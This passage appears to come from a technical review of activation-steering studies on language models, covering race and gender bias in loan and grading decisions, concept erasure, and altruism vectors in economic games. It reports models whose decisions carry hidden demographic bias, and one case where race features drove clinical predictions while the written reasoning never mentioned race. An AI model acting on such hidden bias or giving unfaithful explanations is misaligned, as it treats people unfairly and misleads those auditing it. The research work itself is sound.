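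The hidden states at the end of the prompt did differ. The length of the difference vector (Black minus White) grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal, learns to ignore it, and finally flattens it as a kind of fail-safe.

The growth in the racial signal may simply reflect longer hidden states in later layers, as with Ma's dot products. The vector was about 1 per cent of the size of an individual hidden state both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

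The final drop could come from the software, because Tripathy and Buckmann used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which normally returns the last layer's states after a normalisation step that rescales them. The paired states also pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer, whereas a fail-safe that removes racial differences should make them more similar.

### Four steering tests

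For the steering tests, Tripathy and Buckmann drew 100 of the pairs at random. They added the difference vector $\mu$ to the hidden states at every second layer, with coefficients between 5 and 40. Applications with White-associated names received $+\mu$, which pushes the hidden states towards the Black average, and those with Black-associated names received $-\mu$. Splitting each group by its original decision gives four conditions.

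| Name | Original decision | Applications | Push towards | Decisions that flipped in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | Approve | 32 | Black average | Almost all, at layers 18 to 24 with a coefficient of 40 |
| Black-associated | Approve | 31 | White average | Few |
| White-associated | Deny | 68 | Black average | Few |
| Black-associated | Deny | 69 | White average | Few |

The main result, a near-complete reversal of decisions, therefore rests on 32 applications in a few middle layers. But the injection probably didn't just break the model and leave it answering B. A vector of the same length and opposite sign changed few decisions on the approved applications with Black-associated names, so the vector's direction matters.

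Tripathy and Buckmann reason that a model that treated the two groups symmetrically would flip both groups' approvals equally often, so they interpret the difference as a hidden bias that works in one direction. But if the vector simply lowers the decision margin when added and raises it when subtracted, adding it would turn White-name approvals into denials, and subtracting it would turn Black-name denials into approvals. White-name denials and Black-name approvals would stay the same. The Black-name approvals did survive, but this account doesn't explain why so few Black-name denials became approvals.

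How far each application was from the threshold may explain this result. The model denied nearly three quarters of the applications, and its average margin was clearly negative at low credit scores. If a typical approved application has a margin of 2 and a typical denied one has a margin of −6, a push of 4 toward denial flips the first, but a push of 4 toward approval leaves the second denied. Comparing the average change in margin in each direction would show whether the vector is stronger one way or the applications just started at different distances from the threshold. The researchers already calculate margins for the unsteered model.

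Flip rates can miss real effects because they count only changed labels. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tests race vectors on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and UTICalc, a dataset about urinary infections in young children. Steering with one of the vectors changed the predicted probabilities without flipping any labels. A vector learned from COMPAS also behaved differently on the two datasets, so a race vector's effect on one kind of decision does not reliably predict its effect on another.

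The asymmetry also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, approvals were again equal and the difference vector again grew, but steering worked in later layers and worked best on applications with Black-associated names, which it pushed towards the White average. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Ma's experiments, also had equal approvals and a growing difference vector, but steering did not reliably flip its decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, so the model would often have written something else if it had not been restricted to those two answers. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that the model is too small. The direction of the asymmetry in Gemma can't be taken as a general fact about how language models treat Black borrowers.

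### What a coefficient of 40 says about ordinary use

A coefficient of 1 adds the average difference that the names make. Tripathy and Buckmann tested no coefficients between 0 and 5, and nearly all the White-name approvals flipped only at 40. Since the vector is about 1 per cent of the size of a hidden state, the largest addition is about 40 per cent of that size, far more than any change of name produces.

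The large effect at a scale of 40 is compatible with almost no effect at a scale of 1. If adding 40 copies of the vector lowers the decision margin by 8, and the response is proportional, one copy lowers it by 0.2 and changes only approved applications with a margin below 0.2. The effect of one copy could be even smaller, because the vector may affect decisions only once it moves the model's hidden states outside their normal range. The comparison of 1,500 pairs is better evidence about ordinary use than any of the steering tests, because swapping names changes the input by an amount that occurs in ordinary use.

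Strong steering can also make a model's output incoherent. Van Koevering and Field steered Llama-3.2-3B along the direction that separates writing styles associated with women and men. The output took on the expected style but was coherent only within a narrow range of steering coefficients. They attribute this to an overlap between style and other features the model needs for writing.

The steering result would matter more for ordinary use if realistic prompts could move the hidden state as far as the injection does. An application might mention a historically Black university, a neighbourhood and a church as well as a name. Researchers could measure how far such prompts shift the state along the racial vector. If the shift never exceeds two or three times the effect of a name, the results at 20 or 40 come from states that the model doesn't normally reach.

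Changing the context can also reveal hidden bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models which looked fair in simple hiring tests showed race and gender biases of up to 12 per cent once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to be selective. A model that approves applicants equally with one short mortgage prompt may therefore not do so in a bank. Tripathy and Buckmann produced racial gaps in Gemma with adversarial instructions and light fine-tuning, but the model could have produced these gaps without using the direction they injected.

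### Late-layer vectors and names of the same race

Steering had little effect in Gemma's later layers, even though the difference vector was longest there. To test whether the late vectors were just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann injected the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24. The layer 46 vector flipped all 32 White-name approvals with a coefficient of only 10. At low coefficients, the vectors from layers 44 and 46 worked better than layer 24's own vector.

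The late vectors clearly contain something that can affect the decision, as one might expect, since whatever earlier layers add to the residual stream tends to stay there. The late vectors are also longer, so comparing vectors by the number of copies added is uneven. If layer 46's vector is four times as long as layer 24's, ten copies of it make as large a push as 40 copies of layer 24's. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show whether the late ones point in a more effective direction.

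Steering may have a weak effect in late layers because the choice between A and B is largely determined by then, and few layers remain in which a change to the applicant's apparent race could affect it. The weak effect therefore does not mean that the model has learned to ignore race. Steering by credit score would be a useful comparison, because if a credit-score vector also stops working after layer 24, the timing of the decision explains the pattern, rather than the suppression of race.

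Any two sets of names will produce some difference vector, so Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. These placebo vectors were much shorter, in absolute terms and relative to the hidden states, and flipped far fewer approvals. Their shorter length is good evidence that the main vector reflects a difference between the Black and White name lists. That difference could be race, but the names may also differ in how common they are or what social class they suggest.

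The placebo's weak effect on decisions is less informative because its vector is shorter than the racial one. At the same coefficient, a shorter vector changes the model's activations less, so it would flip fewer decisions even if its direction were just as effective. Tripathy and Buckmann report no test using a placebo or random vector of the same length as the racial one.

### Searching for a race feature

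If the difference vector represents race, some component of the model's states might respond specifically to race. Tripathy and Buckmann looked for one with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. They used published autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, for four of Gemma's layers and estimated how much each feature differed between Black-associated and White-associated names, controlling for the financial details and the county. The features that differed most had no recognisable connection with race.

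They suggest that the model spreads racial information over many features, or that the autoencoders are too small to have a feature for it. The autoencoders may also have lost the signal, because they reproduce hidden states only approximately and a difference of 1 per cent could easily disappear in the error.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had more success with Gemma-2 models. They found features that correlated with Black patients, and activating those features raised the predicted risk that a patient would become "belligerent". Although this was the only change, the models' written reasoning didn't mention race as a factor. Using the features to reduce bias helped in simple settings but much less in realistic clinical tasks. Since the search for race features succeeded here, the failure in the mortgage study is not a general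 limit of the method, and a failed search is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent race.

### Adding a signal and erasing one

Steering a woman's hidden state towards the male average shifts the state but does not remove the gender signal. Suppose gender lies along $v = (1, 0)$, and two people have the hidden states $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Adding $-2v$ to both gives $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which are as easy to tell apart as before.

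Concept erasure instead tries to remove the information, so that nobody can recover the person's gender from the edited state. The simplest version subtracts each hidden state's component along the concept's direction, as Ma did for partial vectors. Both people then have the state $(0, 1)$. A variant called affine editing sets the component to a chosen value, such as the midpoint between the groups, instead of zero. More thorough linear methods remove several directions, and one of them, LEACE, provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the concept. A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept, for example if the states of one group are more spread out than those of the other.

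In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested how much information about the original gender survives steering. They gave Llama-2-7B short biographies with known genders and professions, followed by a cue to continue the text. They then changed the last hidden state before the output layer to make the model more likely to produce words of the opposite gender, and trained new nonlinear probes to recover the person's original gender and profession from the altered states.

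| Intervention | Original gender recovered | Prefers words of the new gender | Profession recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | – | 56.2% |
| Simai and colleagues' method | 63.3% | 99.2% | 49.5% |
| MiMiC | 89.1% | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| Mean matching | 93.8% | 81.4% | 56.2% |
| Activation addition | 99.3% | 92.6% | 56.2% |

Activation addition, the kind of steering that Ma and Tripathy and Buckmann used, changed the preferred words in 92.6 per cent of cases. Yet the probes recovered the original gender almost perfectly from the steered states, much better than from the unsteered ones.

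Overshooting can make gender easier to recover. For example, if women score 1 on average along the gender direction and men −1, with a standard deviation of 1.3 in each group, a threshold at zero classifies 78 per cent of them correctly. Pushing every woman down by 4 and every man up by 4 changes the averages to −3 and 3. A new probe can then classify 99 per cent correctly by labelling negative scores as women and positive scores as men. Overshooting can't be the whole explanation, because mean matching moves each group by exactly the distance between the two averages and still made gender easier to recover. MiMiC, which also matches how the states are spread around the average, left the original gender somewhat less recoverable than mean matching did, but still more recoverable than doing nothing.

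Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder instead. Its encoder $e$ compresses a hidden state $x$ into a code, and its decoder $d$ rebuilds the state from this code and a separate gender label $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), c) \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \text{HSIC}(e(x), c),$$

where HSIC measures how strongly the code depends on gender and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The decoder gets the gender from the label, so the code can do without it. Keeping only the code erases gender, while decoding it with the opposite label rewrites the state for the other gender.

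This reduced recovery of the original gender to 63.3 per cent, still above the roughly 54 per cent that always guessing "male" would achieve on the full dataset. Accuracy on profession fell by 6.7 percentage points. Rewriting the state at every generated word also made the text much less natural. The model's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 2.28 to 8.97, compared with 2.36 for activation addition. Adding only the difference between the two decoded versions kept perplexity at 2.46 and changed the preferred words in 89.5 per cent of cases. This is also a form of addition, but the vector depends on the individual state, so it can allow for gender having different effects in different texts.

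The new probes were trained on the altered states, but the output layer was not, and it mostly produced words as though the gender had changed. In a study of decisions, adding a direction tests whether it can change a choice, while erasing it tests whether the choice depends on the information removed. To test whether gender causes the small gap in the Dictator Game, a researcher could erase the gender information from every trial and check whether female personas still give more.

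Erasing a demographic signal can make hidden states more alike without making decisions more alike. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend books, films and games to users with identical histories, changing only a sentence such as "The user is a woman". Steering reduced the difference between the paired hidden states by a factor of up to eight, yet the recommendations diverged more in every condition they tested. Even without steering, the correlation between the difference in hidden states and the difference in recommendations was weak, rarely exceeding 0.22.

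### Opposite signs and random vectors

Steering can also make decisions more alike for the wrong reason. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied small models that rank documents for a search query. They compared the scores of documents that were identical except for male, female or neutral words, and computed a steering vector from the difference. The gap between male and female versions shrank towards zero whether they added the vector to the input embeddings or subtracted it.

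A vector that represents gender should favour female versions with one sign and male versions with the other. The researchers acknowledge that the injection may only have added noise that hid the difference. An auditor who tested one sign and measured only the size of the gap would have counted the result as successful debiasing. When the researchers steered the late attention components instead, reversing the sign moved the scores in the opposite direction, as expected. But those components also match words in the query with words in the document, so the vector may have changed relevance as well as gender.

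Random vectors of the same length are a more general check on noise. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used them in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a study of seven biases in models that grade answers from 1 to 10. One bias concerns the author's social identity, and its negative version adds a note that the answer comes from, for instance, an extremist. For each bias, they derived a vector from pairs of identical answers with and without the cue. They injected this vector into Llama-3.1-8B while it graded answers without any cue, and measured the shift in the distribution of scores. They then repeated this with five random vectors at the same layer and strength, and with the vectors of other biases.

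| Negative cue | Its own vector | Other biases' vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's social identity | 2.65 points | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Majority opinion | 3.43 points | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Academic authority | 1.62 points | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Claimed revision | 1.13 points | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The identity vector moved scores more than nine times as far as the average random vector, so the effect isn't just the result of perturbing the model. But random vectors are a weak control, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every direction the model uses, including the one that determines the score.

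The other biases' vectors are a harder test, and they produced about 40 per cent of the identity vector's effect, so part of that effect is not about identity. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues built the vectors only from pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. A vector built from such pairs encodes that the answer will get a low score as well as that an extremist wrote it, much as Ma's decision vector encodes the rules of the game. Xu and colleagues claim only that their vectors are sufficient to produce biased scores, and leave open whether the model normally produces them the same way.

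The mortgage study could use both kinds of control at layers 18 to 24. Besides random vectors, Tripathy and Buckmann could inject the difference vector between two counties, or between two groups of White-associated names, each scaled to the length of the racial vector. If these controls reverse as many White-name approvals as the racial vector does, the reversals have little to do with race. If they reverse hardly any, the racial direction specifically influences the decision when a researcher amplifies it, even though the names alone leave approval rates equal.

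## Steering generosity and other persona traits across games

Traits that describe the choice itself affect a model's decisions much more than gender labels do, even in a prompt. The word "selfish", unlike "female", nearly specifies how much money to give away. The gender labels in Ma's Dictator Game and the names in the mortgage study barely changed average decisions, so there was little for steering to reproduce.

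*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) is a Federal Reserve staff paper, co-written by Palmer, in which seven open models played the Dictator Game as 60 fictional Americans, with about 25,000 trials per model. Each profile included a short character sketch and details such as age, sex, education, occupation and home town. In six of the models, the persona and its position in the prompt together explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in offers. In Gemma 3, they explained 65 per cent. Gemma 3 gave nothing without a persona, and with one its offers depended especially on the persona's college major, home and appetite for risk.

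Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, changed a single adjective instead. Llama-3.1-8B gave away an average of 49.1 per cent of its $100 as "a generous decision maker", 22.1 per cent as "a selfish decision maker", and 46.4 per cent with neither adjective. In Ma's game, the same model was only about five percentage points more likely to give when it played a woman.

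### Persona vectors from everyday dilemmas

Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector from answers to moral dilemmas, without economic games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas on subjects such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers. The researchers collected answers to each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged self-sacrifice and five that encouraged self-interest, which gave 500 combinations. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the altruism of each answer from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50.

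They ran Qwen 2.5-7B over each answer and averaged its hidden states across all the tokens. If $P_i^{(\ell)}$ and $N_i^{(\ell)}$ are the averages for the altruistic and selfish answers in pair $i$, and $S$ is the set of pairs they kept, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$x^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left( P_i^{(\ell)} - N_i^{(\ell)} \right).$$

This is a difference vector like Ma's, except that the two groups differ in how the model was told to behave. Sun and Zhang added it at layer 20 of 28 while the model played.

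Steering with a coefficient of 3 raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55 out of $100. It also raised offers in the Ultimatum Game and in an Apology Game, where the model decides how much to pay a player it caused to lose $100. The wording of the model's explanations changed too. "Utility" appeared 1.5 times per Dictator Game response at a coefficient of −3 and 0.02 times at 3. "Kind" appeared 1.1 times at 3 and almost never without steering.

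Negative steering worked much less well. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but at more negative coefficients, offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games went up. This is one reason Sun and Zhang suspect that altruism and selfishness lie on different axes.

The model's starting point could also explain the asymmetry. Without any instruction, Qwen's answers had about the same altruism ratings and positions along the vector as its answers under the selfish instructions. If selfish answers lie at 0 along the vector and altruistic ones at 1, the model starts near 0. Adding the vector once moves it to about 1, as altruistic instructions do, but subtracting it once moves it to about −1, which is outside the range that the instructions produce. A gift of $15 also has little room to fall. Llama-3.1-8B starts near the generous end, with a neutral gift 2.7 percentage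 points below its generous gift and 24.3 points above its selfish one, so it has more room to move down than up.

The rise in offers under strong negative steering also raises a doubt about the main result. If strong steering in either direction increases offers, some of the increase to $55 may come from disturbing the model, which could make it default to a common answer such as half. Steering with random vectors of the same length would measure this effect, but Sun and Zhang report no such test.

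### Forgiving talk and unforgiving choices

The researchers measured both what the model wrote and what it chose, and steering did not always affect the two equally. In the Apology Game, altruism ratings tripled as the steering coefficient rose from 0 to 5, while the payment grew by only half.

The gap between the ratings of the model's text and its choices was wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios, such as a Trust Game with a partner who had returned nothing the last time. Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in all eight, so steering would have appeared to work if they had only rated the text. But the model's choices became less forgiving in the Trust Game, in a game where it could pay to punish a greedy partner, and in one where it chose a partner with a good or bad record. In the Trust Game, the steered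 model wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent around $30. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and consider what it could earn by investing.

How they built the vector may explain this. They selected answers by rating their text, then averaged over every token of each answer, so the vector represents how forgiving the advice sounds. A forgiving adviser may well recommend rebuilding trust in small steps. The amount sent isn't a pure measure of forgiveness either, because a player who sends $80 to an unreliable partner may be hoping for a profit.

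In the Trust Game, the amount the model sends also depends on how much it expects to get back. Sun and Zhang built a separate vector for expecting altruism from instructions to assume that people are generous or selfish. It changed predictions about the other player more than the own-altruism vector did, but this could be because it is the stronger vector overall. Ruling that out requires testing whether the own-altruism vector has the larger effect on the model's own gifts. If it does, the two vectors separate the model's generosity from its expectations.

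### Finding altruism features

A difference vector contains everything that differs between two sets of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which revealed no race feature in the mortgage study, can help to separate the ingredients. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the two formulas. An encoder turns the hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

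$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and training keeps most of the numbers in $z$ at zero. Each number is the activation of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Suppose two features are active, with activations 3 and 0.5 and directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the constants are zero. The rebuilt state is $3(1, 0) + 0.5(0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 0.4)$. Raising the second activation by 1 adds $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the state, so steering a feature also means adding a vector.

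*Steering LLMs?* treats the features as linear probes without known labels. Researchers don't train the autoencoder to detect altruism, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

Zhang and colleagues used published autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B with more than eight million features across its 32 layers. At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of the generous prompt and subtracted the state at the last token of the selfish prompt. They then scored each feature by how far this difference $\delta$ extends along the feature's direction $d_i$:

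$$A_i = \langle \delta, d_i \rangle.$$

They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, which changed the sum of money, used words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or rephrased the task. They kept only features that were among the highest-scoring in their layer for all nine pairs and always had the same sign. The 2,048 with the highest average scores made up 0.024 per cent of all features and were most common around layer 20.

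To test whether these features affect the gift, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model with the selfish prompt but replaced the activations of the chosen features with those from the generous prompt, and also did the reverse. Patching has an advantage over steering with a large coefficient because each feature takes a value it has under one of the two prompts. Patching all 2,048 features moved the gifts strongly towards those of the other prompt.

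Zhang and colleagues checked which features were also active in standard benchmarks. They labelled 327 features "System 1" because they were relatively more active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and another 328 "System 2" because they were relatively more active in multi-step problems, such as school mathematics. These 655 features accounted for almost all of the patching effect, and the other 1,393 contributed little.

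Most of the effect came from the features associated with multi-step problems. Under the generous prompt, switching them to their selfish values lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Switching the features associated with quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and switching an equally large random sample of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. The random sample is a demanding control because its features also distinguish the two prompts. The names of these two groups come from a theory of human thought, but Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they don't show human-like reasoning in the model.

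### Transfer to other games

Patching needs a matching pair of prompts. To steer under a neutral prompt, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features into one vector per layer:

$$f^{(\ell)} = \sum_i \Delta f_i \, d_i, \qquad \tilde{h}^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha f^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the difference in feature $i$'s activation between the generous and selfish prompts, and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1, compared with 40 in the mortgage study, but they added a vector at every layer that had any of the features, except the first and last. Additions to the residual stream tend to persist, so the total change may be much larger than the difference between the two prompts.

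They derived the vector from the Dictator Game and applied it unchanged to other games. In the Trust Game, the model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with a coefficient of 1 and 2.8 per cent with −1. Contributions in the Public Goods Game and offers in the Ultimatum Game also moved in the expected directions, as did gifts in a Dictator Game where the recipient received either a quarter of the amount given or four times the amount given.

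In the Ultimatum Game, positive steering raised the lowest offer the model would accept as responder. This fits a preference for equal shares but not simple kindness, because refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a responder who cares about the other player should settle for less.

The result is also consistent with a preference for the number 50. Zhang and colleagues measured the gift from the model's next-token probabilities and took the hidden states immediately before that token, when the model may already be leaning towards a particular number. They found that one feature makes "split" and "50" more likely, and another makes "zero" and "0" more likely. A vector made from such features could raise gifts by making "50" a more likely answer, without representing anything about the other player.

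As a placebo test, the researchers applied the vector to three trick questions, such as how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't just disrupt the model's use of numbers. But neither 0 nor 50 is a plausible answer to any of these questions, so the test could easily miss a moderate push towards those numbers.

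Zhang and colleagues also had the model divide $100 between a safe and a risky asset, and between today and next year. In both tasks, 0 and 50 are natural answers but no other person is involved, which makes them better placebo tests for the number problem. However, the researchers only plot the results and don't discuss whether the vector changed the choices. Another simple test would be to ask the model how much it would keep instead of how much it would give. A selfish player would then answer 100 and a generous one 50, so a vector for selfishness should raise the answer, while a vector for the number zero should lower it.

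### Prompts, features and probes in one model

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of changing the behaviour of Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. One task was a lottery, in which the model chose between a certain 50 tokens (the game's currency) and an even chance of winning a prize that varied in size. A player who cares only about average winnings switches to the gamble when the prize reaches 100 tokens. In the other task, the model was the responder in an Ultimatum Game over 100 tokens.

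For feature steering, they encoded the hidden state at layer 50, increased the activation of a chosen feature and decoded the result:

$$z' = z + \alpha e_i, \qquad \tilde{h} = f_{\text{dec}}(z'),$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for all the others. Another language model, Claude, had labelled the features. For the lottery, Fan and colleagues boosted two that seemed related to risk, although the label of one of them describes risky operations "that require caution".

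For probe steering, they trained a logistic regression to predict the model's choice from its hidden states at layer 48. They then added $\lambda w / \lVert w \rVert$ to the hidden state, where $w$ is the regression's weight vector and $\lambda$ sets the steering strength.

The prompts ranged from a one-line persona to worked examples. The strongest version contained six examples with written reasoning, and the researchers varied how many ended in taking the gamble or accepting the offer.

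| Method | Prize at which the model switches to the gamble | Lowest offer it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | About 125 | About 30 |
| Persona prompt | 20 | 10 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 97 to 101 | About 10 to 40 |
| Probe steering | About 30 to 200 | 30 to 60 |

Persona prompts had large effects that were hard to control. Telling the model it was "barely" inclined to take risks did nothing, while "slightly" made it gamble for a prize of only 20 to 25. Boosting the risk features gave more gradual control. The model switched to gambling at a prize of around 75 when the boost was moderate and 65 to 70 when it was stronger.

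Probe steering covered the widest range in the lottery, and the switching points missed their targets by about 2 tokens on average. But Fan and colleagues found the steering strength for each target by trying different values until the result was close enough. The small error shows that a suitable strength exists for each target, but not that they could have predicted it for a new task.

In the Ultimatum Game, steering had little advantage over prompting. Changing the worked examples from all refusals to all acceptances lowered the smallest accepted offer from about 40 to 10, a range as wide as the probe produced. The same method failed in the lottery, where the switching point stayed close to 100 whatever the examples showed. The researchers ran these prompts on a separate installation of the model that switched at around 100 even without examples, so the lottery figures aren't strictly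 comparable with the baseline of 125. Asking the model to reason before answering made it more cautious, with a switching point of about 140.

Prompting outperformed steering even on a creativity test in which the model listed uses for a brick. Prompting the model to reason before answering raised its score by 1.52 points on a ten-point scale, while boosting creativity features lowered it by 0.23.

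### What the choice probes learn

The probes for the lottery and the Ultimatum Game have the same weakness as Ma's decision vector. Fan and colleagues labelled each lottery trial "high risk-taking" if the model chose the gamble, and used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The lottery prompts differ only in the size of the prize, and large prizes usually led to the gamble, so the probe could learn to detect a large prize. Its 82 per cent accuracy on held-out trials is therefore no evidence that it learned anything about the model's attitude to risk.

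Steering along such a direction could make the model act as though the prize were larger than it is, which would lower the switching point just as a greater appetite for risk would. Offering the model a choice between a certain 50 tokens and a certain 40 would help distinguish the two explanations. A risk-seeking model would still take the 50, but a model that overestimates the second amount might take the 40.

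In the Ultimatum Game, the researchers labelled acceptance "high altruism". A purely selfish responder also accepts any positive offer, so the label can't distinguish altruism from self-interest. The label also conflicts with the results from Zhang and colleagues, whose generous direction made the responder demand more. If both vectors worked as described in the same model, one would make it accept low offers and the other would make it refuse them, though both are meant to add altruism.

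Researchers could separate the trait from the prompt by keeping the prize fixed and comparing trials with different instructions about risk. This is closer to how Sun and Zhang built their vectors. Comparing different choices under the same prompt would also work, as it would for Ma's decision vector.

Studies disagree on whether sparse autoencoders steer better than simpler vectors. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites comparisons in which autoencoders did not consistently beat difference vectors or other linear methods, whereas *Steering LLMs?* argues that they can. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the plain difference between the generous and selfish states would have steered the same games. Even if it had worked equally well, the autoencoder features would have been useful because they revealed that part of the vector favours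 particular numbers.

### Control vectors from a currency trade

Cook and colleagues also used difference vectors, which they call control vectors. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". The prompts disguised the Dictator Game as a currency trade, in which a trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer. As in the original game, offering zero earns the trader the most money. Even without steering, the disguise made most models more selfish, which Cook and colleagues attribute partly to the models no longer recognising a famous experiment.

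They subtracted the internal states for the fair prompt from those for the rational one, and added the difference to the models' internal states as they played the ordinary Dictator Game. Positive coefficients moved offers towards zero, and negative ones moved them towards an equal split. Gemma 3, which otherwise offered nothing, also made more equal offers, but only at extreme coefficients. The transfer is encouraging because the vector came from a story about currency. But both tasks ask for a proportion between 0 and 1, so the vector could again encode a preference for particular numbers.

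Control vectors shifted choices more reliably than personas did, but the two methods also used different traits. The personas described people such as a secretary or an accountant, while the vectors came from the words "rational" and "fair". To isolate the effect of the method, researchers could put those words in the prompt of the ordinary game, or build a vector from the differences between the secretary and the accountant. Zhang and colleagues produced a 27-point gap with a single adjective, which suggests that the choice of trait may matter more than whether researchers apply it through the prompt or the hidden states.

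The same method was unreliable in a more complicated task, where an unemployed worker decides each day whether to accept a permanent job or wait for a better offer. Cook and colleagues built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, and estimated the model's patience from the wages it accepted. The risk vector changed estimated patience over a wide range in Phi 4, a Microsoft model, but had no effect on it in Gemma 3 at any strength. Fairness nearly determines the choice in the Dictator Game, but patience is a much weaker guide to which wage to accept, because the best choice also depends on unemployment benefits, other likely offers and the chance of dying before the next offer.

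### From one persona to another

An altruism vector from a neutral prompt would have limited use in social simulations if it stopped working when the model played a different persona. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied this kind of transfer with choices between tasks instead of economic games. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose which task to complete from pairs that included mathematics, fiction and harmful requests. From thousands of choices, they calculated how much the model favours each task, and trained a linear probe to predict this from the model's hidden states.

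They trained the probe only on the model's default role as a helpful assistant. They then added the probe's direction at the tokens that describe one task and subtracted it at those that describe the other. Across six other personas, this changed the average chance of choosing a given task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. The added vectors were at most 6 per cent as long as a typical hidden state. Random directions of the same length had no effect in the default role.

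The "evil" persona is the most informative case because its preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that only recognised tasks the assistant likes should have failed to predict the evil persona's preferences, but the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.24. Though weak, this correlation suggests that the probe's direction partly represents what the current character prefers.

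If generosity works similarly, the same altruism vector could raise gifts for both male and female personas, though possibly by different amounts. Even for task choices, however, the probe's direction produced no comparable steering in Qwen-3.5-122B, and probes trained on that model's assistant role predicted almost nothing about a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. The intervention also requires written options, so a researcher using it in the Dictator Game would have to ask the model to choose between "give $10" and "give nothing" instead of letting it name an amount.

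### Why trait vectors work better

The main reason is probably that the traits have larger effects to begin with. Suppose a generosity vector and a gender vector, each added once, reproduce 40 per cent of their labels' effects. The generosity vector would change the average gift by about 11 percentage points. The gender vector would change the chance of a gift by two points, which is no more than the typical random error when comparing two groups of 1,000 trials. The gender vector would therefore seem to have failed, even though both vectors had worked equally well.

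Researchers also build trait vectors from examples close to the behaviour they want to change. Sun and Zhang discarded answers that didn't express the trait strongly enough, and Zhang and colleagues derived their vector from the Dictator Game itself. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) tested directly whether this closeness helps, by comparing vectors built by matching the model's internal states to its measured risk preferences with vectors built from contrasting prompts. The first kind was better at steering risky choices, judgements of risk and descriptions of risky events.

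*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) suggests another possible reason. Steering was more effective for internal traits such as neuroticism than for public figures and complex characters, which require specific knowledge that a vector can't supply, such as Marie Curie's biography. A 35-year-old woman in an economic game falls somewhere in between. "Female" is a simple label, but for it to affect how much the model gives, the model has to draw on associations between women and generosity, which may be weak or inconsistent.

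The same closeness makes success less surprising, since we would expect a vector derived from instructions to be generous to make a model generous. The transfer from everyday dilemmas to the Dictator Game is stronger evidence of a general representation of altruism, because the dilemmas didn't ask the model to divide $100. Zhang and colleagues have better controls, but they derived their vector from the token position just before the model writes an amount.

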